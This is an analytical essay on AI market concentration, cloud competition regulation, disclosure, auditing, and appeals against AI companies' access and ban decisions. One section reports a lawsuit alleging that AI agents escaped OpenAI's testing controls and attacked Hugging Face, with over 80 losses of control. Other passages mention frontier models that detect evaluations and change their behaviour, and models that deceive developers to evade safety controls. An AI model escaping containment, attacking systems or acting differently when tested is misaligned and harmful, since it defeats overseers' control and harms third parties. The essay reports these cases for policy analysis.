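Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud are the three largest cloud providers. For the shares below, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* gives Statista's worldwide figures for the first quarter of 2026, TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* cites European Commission data, and Engadget's *UK seeks greater regulatory power over Microsoft and Amazon Web Services* reports the British competition authority's ranges from January 2025. The last column is the lowest Herfindahl-Hirschman score consistent with the shares.

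| Market | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud | Minimum index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Europe | 30% | 25% | not given | 1,525 |
| United Kingdom | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825 |

The British market exceeds 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration, even at the bottom of the ranges. The world market could be above or below that threshold, depending on how smaller firms divide the remaining 37%. These are shares of all cloud computing, and the split for AI work may be different.

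Customers' behaviour is more worrying than the providers' market shares. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, found in 2025 that switching between cloud providers was "extremely rare" (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026). Small and medium-sized customers also seldom used more than one provider. The CMA's reasons, as listed in Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026), are that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, technical staff know only the one they trained on, and providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. Microsoft also charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers who run it on Azure.

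A newcomer with a better, cheaper cloud might therefore win few of its rivals' existing customers. It would do better with first-time customers, and AI is producing a lot of new demand. But the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) observes that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor in choosing a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand.

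### The evidence from airlines

These obstacles would matter less if the threat of entry alone restrained incumbents. Economists have tested this idea on airlines, where a carrier that already flies from both ends of a route can easily start flying the route between them. If the market were perfectly contestable, the number of carriers on a route would not affect fares. Graham, Kaplan and Sibley (1983) found in *Efficiency and Competition in the Airline Industry* that after deregulation, fares were higher on more concentrated routes.

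Potential entry has some effect on prices. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied routes on which the low-cost airline Southwest had begun to serve both airports but did not yet fly between them. Incumbents cut their fares on these routes, and over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying between the airports. Kwoka and Shumilkina (2010), in *The Price Effect of Eliminating Potential Competition*, found that when USAir merged with Piedmont, fares rose by 5% to 6% on routes that one of them had served and the other could easily have entered.

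So a potential rival restrains prices, but usually less than an actual one. Southwest was an unusually credible threat because it already had aircraft and staff at both airports. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large company that has data centres and researchers but doesn't yet sell a particular product. A start-up without computing capacity is unlikely to make established companies cut prices.

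### Natural monopoly or commodity?

Some economists expect the number of leading developers to shrink. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose training a model costs F, however many people use it, and answering each query costs c. One developer answering Q queries spends F + cQ. If n developers each train a model and divide the same queries, they spend nF + cQ in total. The extra cost, (n − 1)F, grows as training gets more expensive.

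Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models should be intense. They want antitrust authorities to keep the market contestable, above all by stopping a monopoly in models from spreading to the products that rely on them. They also want regulators to set quality and safety standards, because a monopolist would be under less pressure from customers to meet them. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra describe the leading developers as fierce competitors but warn that the market could become concentrated in future. It could tip towards one developer, or companies that own several layers of the AI supply chain could use their position in one to favour themselves in another.

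The economist Brad DeLong takes nearly the opposite view in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. He argues that if the top model's lead over its rivals on Epoch's index has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. Models would then be a commodity, and the profits would go to whoever can put a customer's own data to use. The percentages are weak evidence because the index's zero point is set by convention, like that of the Celsius scale, so a percentage lead has no clear meaning. The lag in months is a better measure, and it gives DeLong some support.

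Falling prices are the other main argument against the monopoly view. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. This surely helps customers, but it may be due mostly to better chips and algorithms, and monopolists also cut prices when their costs fall. In the textbook case of a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on half of any reduction in the cost of each unit. Judging whether competition is working would require knowing how developers' margins have changed, but developers publish little about the costs of individual models.

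Both sides can be right about different periods. Several developers are competing hard today, and they may continue as long as investors pay for their training runs. If F keeps growing faster than revenue, some will drop out. The formula also leaves out the benefits of duplication. Rivals try different methods, and one may find a better method that a sole developer might never look for.

The natural-monopoly argument has some official support in cloud computing. The CMA suggested in January 2025, Engadget reports, that the capital and scale required may put "a natural limit" on the number of effective competitors. It concluded that competition among those few needs to work well.

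### What the law can do

European Union law uses "contestability" in a sense close to Baumol's. Recital 32 of the Digital Markets Act defines it as the ability of companies to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge a "gatekeeper" on the merits of their products and services. A gatekeeper is a large platform that businesses depend on to reach their customers. This is contestability of position, because the challengers are other companies. The Act does require gatekeepers to offer fair terms of access and a way to settle disputes about them, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks.

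On 18 November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft, already gatekeepers for other services under the Digital Markets Act, should also be gatekeepers for AWS and Azure. Neither cloud service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. According to *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), the Commission can still designate a service if it is an important gateway, and a third investigation is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing.

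On 25 June 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that both services qualify, citing their entrenched positions, lock-in and high switching costs. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) reported in October that a final decision was due in November. CNA reported at the end of November that the decision was still a few weeks away, and its sources expected the Commission to confirm the designations and add new conditions. AWS replied that European competition is healthy and that the rules overlap, and Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google Cloud's growth.

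Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, moving data and favouring their own products. Bloomberg counts fines under the Act of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google. But even if the companies complied fully, a newcomer would still have to find its own money, chips and electricity.

The EU's Data Act deals with switching more directly and covers cloud providers of every size. Since September 2025, customers have had the right to leave on no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including egress fees. Customers that use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them. The law can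 do little about staff who know only one system, or about software that has to be rewritten.

Britain has relied on persuasion so far. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to start that process for the time being. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

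According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the companies offered instead to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who switch, lower the fees for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA said the effect on customers' choices remained to be seen. It had found no material progress on Microsoft's software pricing, which was one reason it opened a separate investigation into the company's business software.

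The board's decision went against the advice of the CMA's own inquiry group, and Mondaq asks whether the regulator is underusing its powers. A defender could say that customers got lower fees within months, when a formal case might have taken years. The threat of formal action probably helped. But a competitor that thinks the companies have fallen short has no binding rule to invoke and can only hope that the CMA decides to act.

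On 16 October 2026, after its planned six-month review, the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft could do more to remove the barriers and that it would keep a full investigation under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). On the same day it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. This matters for AI because Microsoft is building AI assistants into programs that most British offices already use, and rival assistants need to work with those programs.

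### What leaving a provider can achieve

Switching providers is a good remedy for some customers. A firm that reaches a model through a simple programming interface and dislikes a new usage rule can often move to a rival in a few days. Developers compete closely enough to care about losing it, at least if it is a big customer. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is even less exposed to a developer's rule changes.

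The new switching rights are designed for customers who choose to leave. If a cloud provider suddenly locks a company out, 180 days of free data transfers help little, because the company needs its systems back within hours. Switching also doesn't recover the losses the company has already suffered.

A firm might use a leading closed model to look for security holes in banks' software. If the model's developer mistakes this work for an attack and closes the account, other leading developers may well have similar rules, so the firm turns to an open-weight model that is six or seven months behind in the skill it needs. The firm can keep working, but it will miss some of the holes that an attacker with a newer model could find.

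The developer may never discover its mistake, since one lost account looks much like another. Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can even protect a bad organisation, because the customers who care most about quality leave first and the organisation no longer hears their complaints. The security firm still doesn't know which rule it is supposed to have broken, and it could lose its next account in the same way.

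## What must outsiders know before they can challenge a decision about AI?

The security firm's options for challenging the closure of its account depend on what the developer tells it. If it learns only that the account is closed, it can ask for a review or complain that it had no warning. If the developer also gives a reason, such as a rule against attacking banks, the firm can argue that the rule doesn't cover tests the banks have paid for. To dispute the facts, it needs the evidence, such as the prompts that the developer's detection system flagged. To show that this system is often wrong, or that the developer treats similar customers differently, the firm needs records of how the developer has acted in many cases, which no single customer can collect.

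People who aren't customers need the same information when a company makes a decision about the models themselves, such as testing a dangerous model without its usual safeguards. They often don't hear about the decision until something goes wrong.

### A published policy and what happened

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November 2026, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from one of those tests and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later,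 and had not followed its internal policies.

Anyone who read OpenAI's assurances in June could not have discovered any of this, because the evidence was in the company's logs and in what its employees knew. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, but according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

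OpenAI also told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

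OpenAI was not alone in disclosing late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promises to err on the side of transparency. As with other published policies, outsiders will have trouble checking whether OpenAI follows it.

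### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All of these companies must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the Office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

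The public can read the frameworks and the model reports, but the law exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer over violations, which include materially false statements about compliance, and can seek up to $1 million for each. A member of the public who notices a broken promise can only report it to the Attorney General or a journalist, and can't make either of them act.

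Observers disagree about how well California can verify what AI companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Later events support ARI's objection. The victim of the Hugging Face attack raised the alarm, and the Attorney General had to use subpoenas to learn about the other incidents.

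The threshold for reporting an incident is also high. A loss of control must cause death or injury to count, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified, although the law separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around safety controls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the bill takes a "very light-touch approach". Even OpenAI now wants stronger rules, and in August 2026 it asked for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

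In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass these changes.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

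The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send a detailed safety report to the European Commission's AI Office before release. They usually bring in outside evaluators, and they report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office can question the reports and, since August 2026, use the Act's enforcement powers. The public gets at most a summary. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office under the Act, but they may have to do so without seeing the full report. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

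### Auditors

An auditor can examine logs and test models on behalf of people who will never have access to them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two laws on the subject that California enacted in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

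Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both California laws faster. But a registry helps people judge an auditor only once a company has hired one. The November recommendations would require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state revoke the licences of verifiers that lack independence or skill.

The usual objection to private auditors is that the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. An audit compromised by this pressure can do more harm than no audit, because regulators and customers may stop looking for problems themselves.

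Experimental evidence indicates that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

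The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central pool would have achieved without the rechecking. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's capacity for harm. Still, the experiment supports the experts' suggestion that California consider assigning auditors itself. Cohen and Suzor suggest further safeguards from financial auditing, such as rotating auditors, barring them from selling other services to the same client, and publishing their reports so that others can criticise the methods.

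Rotating auditors works only if there are enough of them, and the field is small. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it could be to find experts without ties to anyone they might have to judge, though they don't prove bias.

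### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators in its work, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see things that an auditor who arrives just before a release would miss. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

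An evaluator who found a problem could raise it with the company straight away, but whether anyone else could act on it depends on the terms of the arrangement. If the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, the public may hear only the favorable findings. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has reason to soften its criticism. Both pledges are voluntary. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's September order asked his agencies how state law could require external evaluators instead.

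The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so most of the information would go to each company's directors, who could order changes. Outsiders can't enforce the accord because it isn't legally binding, but it may still give them some leverage. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and a state could try the same argument against a company that advertised its compliance but then ignored the accord.

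### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal that a company is breaking its policy when the company has told nobody and no auditor has noticed. SB 53 requires developers to set up an internal channel for such reports. It also forbids them from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue over retaliation, a remedy the public lacks. A regulator who receives such a tip can investigate and demand documents.

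SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer on another team who discovers that a colleague has faked a test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what would worry the public about an AI company is legal. The November recommendations would extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees. Former employees may be especially useful witnesses because they no longer depend on the company for promotion, although they may still hold shares in it.

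### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

| Result | Score out of 100 |
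|---|---|
| IBM, the highest | 95 |
| Average in 2025 | 40 |
| xAI and Midjourney, the lowest | 14 |
| Average in 2024 | 58 |

The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the effects of their models after release. The fall in the average is less significant than it looks, because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies they had not scored before.

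IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, though IBM doesn't compete for the most capable model and may have less to hide from rivals. The index also gives points for disclosing information whether or not anyone has verified it, so a high score, like a published policy, doesn't establish that the company's account is true.

### Who controls the benchmarks?

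Outsiders who want to know what a model can do usually look at its benchmark scores. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that whoever controls the benchmarks has power over what everyone else believes about AI progress. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a predictable bias, ε is random error and B is the validity of the benchmark. If the variance of ε is σ², the random part of the score has a variance of σ²/B², so halving the benchmark's validity quadruples it.

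Benchmarks become less valid as models improve. Questions that all the leading models answer correctly, or that they all fail, don't help to rank them. Developers may also have trained their models on the questions, deliberately or by collecting them from the internet. Replacing these questions requires rare experts, and Esposito and Zhang expect private benchmark producers to invest too little in this because most of the benefit goes to other people.

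Control over a benchmark's design can bias its results. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 60% on medicine, and its rival scores 70% and 80%. If both subjects count equally, the models tie at 75%. If coding counts double, the first model wins by 80% to about 73%, without anyone reporting a false result. Leaving medicine out would also put the first model ahead. A company therefore gains by persuading a benchmark's designers to favour its strengths, and it gains more when regulators or customers rely on the scores.

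Esposito and Zhang derive these incentives from assumptions about how companies behave. Their data, on the pay of more than 1,000 professionals, support the claim that expert question-writers are scarce but don't show that companies have captured any benchmark. There is still reason for concern. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to much of the material. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

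Outsiders can write their own tests for any model they can use, so nobody has complete control over what the public knows about released models. But if a developer keeps a model for internal use, or claims it is too dangerous to release, outsiders have only the developer's test results unless the developer lets someone else test it.

### Does transparency produce accountability?

Disclosure changes little if the people who receive it can't act on it. A hospital might read a developer's framework, learn from a news report that the developer had skipped a promised test, and still have no right to sue under SB 53. In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026) write that the communities most affected by AI often have the least access to remedies, and that large technology companies have more resources than some of the countries they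 negotiate with. They want a permanent international mechanism through which affected communities can document harms, because companies would otherwise supply much of the evidence.

Rost argues that disclosure also becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable. If the developer of COMPAS, the sentencing tool, published its method, any competent statistician could check it. Recent frontier models, however, can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and Rost thinks that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this. An outsider could have all the developer's documents and still not know what the model will do when nobody is testing it. But Rost compares only six systems of oversight, and those for the most capable models are also among the newest and weakest, so better institutions might oversee these models more effectively.

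The main reply is that disclosure can work through people's choices, without anyone bringing a case. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that when Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. This famous result is now in doubt, because Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, attributed the fall in illness to the course of a salmonella outbreak that had begun before the grades came in. Conditions were also unusually favorable to disclosure, since public inspectors did the checking and diners could eat elsewhere. People whose computers are attacked by an escaped AI agent may never have been the developer's customers, so they may have no business to take elsewhere.

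Disclosure can also lead to new rights. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly value SB 53 for the evidence it will give future lawmakers. The response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports this view. Within four months of the news, California had a lawsuit against OpenAI and official proposals for stricter rules. But the proposals are not yet law, and it took a serious attack on a company able to detect and publicise it to prompt this response, so someone with a smaller grievance can't count on a similar one.

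### What should stay secret?

Some disclosures would create serious security risks. Publishing the details of a software flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, and so does publishing a method for getting past a model's safeguards. Test results can contain instructions for making a weapon. If a developer reveals exactly what triggers its misuse detector, criminals can stay just below the threshold.

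Much of what outsiders need is far less risky to publish. A company can usually say that an incident happened, when it happened, how long it took to notice and whether the company broke its own policy, without revealing how to repeat the incident. Some information is dangerous only until a flaw is fixed, and the company can publish it then.

For the rest, developers can use tiered access, which means giving sensitive information to fewer people. One possible division would be:

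| Subject | Public | Regulator | Cleared evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | What happened, when, and the harm | Full report, including causes | Logs and the model itself |
| Dangerous capability | Whether the model has it and who tested it | Detailed results | The tests and the model |
| Benchmark | How the designers choose and score questions | Evidence of leaks and conflicts of interest | Questions still in use |
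| Closed accounts | Number of closures and rate of mistakes | Individual case files | The detection system |

Esposito and Zhang recommend a similar arrangement for benchmarks. In their model, publishing live questions lowers a benchmark's validity because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedures raises it because others can hold the designers to account. They assume both effects, but each is plausible.

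California's law already has some tiers. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify their redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the November recommendations, verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings. Reviewers with security clearance could also see classified evidence.

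Tiered access can still expose secrets, because everyone who receives one can leak it and a regulator's computers can be hacked. It also tempts companies to call embarrassing information dangerous. Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to request information from technology companies, much as people can request government documents, with random audits of how the companies handle the requests. An outsider could then challenge a refusal without having seen the material.

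In the case of the closed account, the developer could show the security firm the rule it had applied and the firm's own prompts, which the firm has already seen. The developer could keep its detector secret and let an evaluator measure and publish the detector's error rate. The firm would then know enough to write an appeal, provided somebody had the authority to hear it.

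## Who can appeal against an AI company's decision, and how often do appeals succeed?

A security firm whose account is closed will probably have to appeal to the developer that closed it. AI companies decide who gets their most capable models, whose accounts to close and which uses to forbid, and they usually review appeals against those decisions themselves. Outside review is much more common for social media, so most of the evidence on appeal outcomes comes from there.

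### Who gets a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Companies with access could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool, an opportunity that competitors without access didn't have.

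Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. It described the wider group as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, a description that fits many others, and it announced no procedure for anyone it turned down. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) offered something closer to a criterion, estimating that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An applicant could dispute an estimate like that if there were a way to appeal.

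Anthropic has had more definite rules since October, when it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) to three tiers of access. The firm that tests banks' software would want the middle tier, which covers authorised attacks on systems. It can qualify with one of several proofs, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm can offer a combination of other evidence, including two certified testers and a client reference. Neither route guarantees approval, and work for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is causing delays.

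A rejected firm can often use these lists to work out what it lacked, and it can apply again after seven days. Reapplying helps if the firm forgot a document, but not much if it thinks Anthropic misjudged what it sent, because the programme's rules mention no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic also keeps "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids, so a rejected applicant may not know whose objection it has to answer.

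OpenAI vets users for a similar programme, Daybreak. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI asks organisations about their security skills and the defensive work they plan. Some people who fail verification can try again, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support agent told a rejected researcher that the process did not allow retries or appeals. The researcher said OpenAI had approved a colleague from the same team.

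OpenAI has also admitted a mistake without undoing it. While correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed some people's access to Daybreak. It apologised for the error but told them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access this way after more than a month and then failing the new check. Nobody has verified that account, but OpenAI's instructions allow for this outcome.

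The companies have good reason to be strict, because one wrong approval could give an attacker a powerful model, while a defender who is wrongly rejected can still use a weaker one. They also have to keep some of their identity checks secret, but an outside reviewer could see those in confidence. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the ideal place to run its large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could also hear appeals from applicants Anthropic had rejected.

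### OpenAI and Cursor

Large business customers usually have a contract, which gives them more grounds to appeal. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

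OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end the service on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not provide Cursor with new models before then.

Cursor was therefore given reasons and more than ten weeks' notice, far more than the security firm got. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor's own team of wrongdoing, and no impartial body examined whether SpaceX was likely to break the terms. A court could have ruled on whether the contract permitted the cancellation, but it would have had much less scope to consider whether the decision was fair or how it affected the developers who had built their work around the tool. Those developers had no part in the dispute, yet OpenAI acknowledged that they would suffer most.

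The companies settled the dispute themselves. OpenAI extended the service on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a deal to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and widens access to Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If those guesses are right, Cursor kept its access to the models because its new owner had something to trade, which few customers have.

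### Closed accounts

Ordinary users have no negotiated contract and nothing to trade. A user banned from Claude can log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team then looks into the case, according to the company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. The same team designs the systems that detect violations, so the review is not independent.

Anthropic publishes the results of appeals, which give at least a rough idea of how often they succeed. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), its update for the second half of 2025, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column is the number of successful appeals divided by the number of appeals.

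| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans more than tripled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or a different mix of people may have appealed, and the totals don't show which.

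They also say little about how many bans were wrong, because most banned users never appeal and those who do are not a random sample. Let e be the share of bans that are mistaken, w the chance that a wrongly banned user appeals, and r the chance that a rightly banned user does. If the reviewers always decide correctly, then

success rate = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

Suppose 1% of bans are mistaken, and 30% of wrongly banned users appeal but only 3% of rightly banned users do. If the company decides every appeal correctly, about 9% of appeals succeed, which is nine times the actual error rate. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, 1% would succeed.

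The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's real figures. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the error rate was 0.4%. If only one in ten did, the company wrongly banned about 420,000 accounts, or 3.7% of those it banned. Somebody would have to check a random sample of bans, including unchallenged ones, to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

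### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that also explains how to challenge the decision. The user then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

Users can also take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform pays the costs and must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

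Complaints to the platforms themselves succeed fairly often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites European Commission figures from February 2026 showing that users had contested 165 million decisions and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, finds a rate of about 40%, though a handful of companies account for nearly all the complaints and each may define a complaint differently.

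The outside bodies handle a tiny fraction of that number. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
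| Examined the content and sided with the user | 1,714 | 17% |
| Examined the content and sided with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| User won by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 59% of the disputes in which the centre could examine the content. Counting defaults as wins raises the figure to 88%, but the centre found a platform wrong on the evidence in only 17% of all decisions. None of these figures is the platforms' overall error rate, since persistent users and campaign groups bring many of the disputes.

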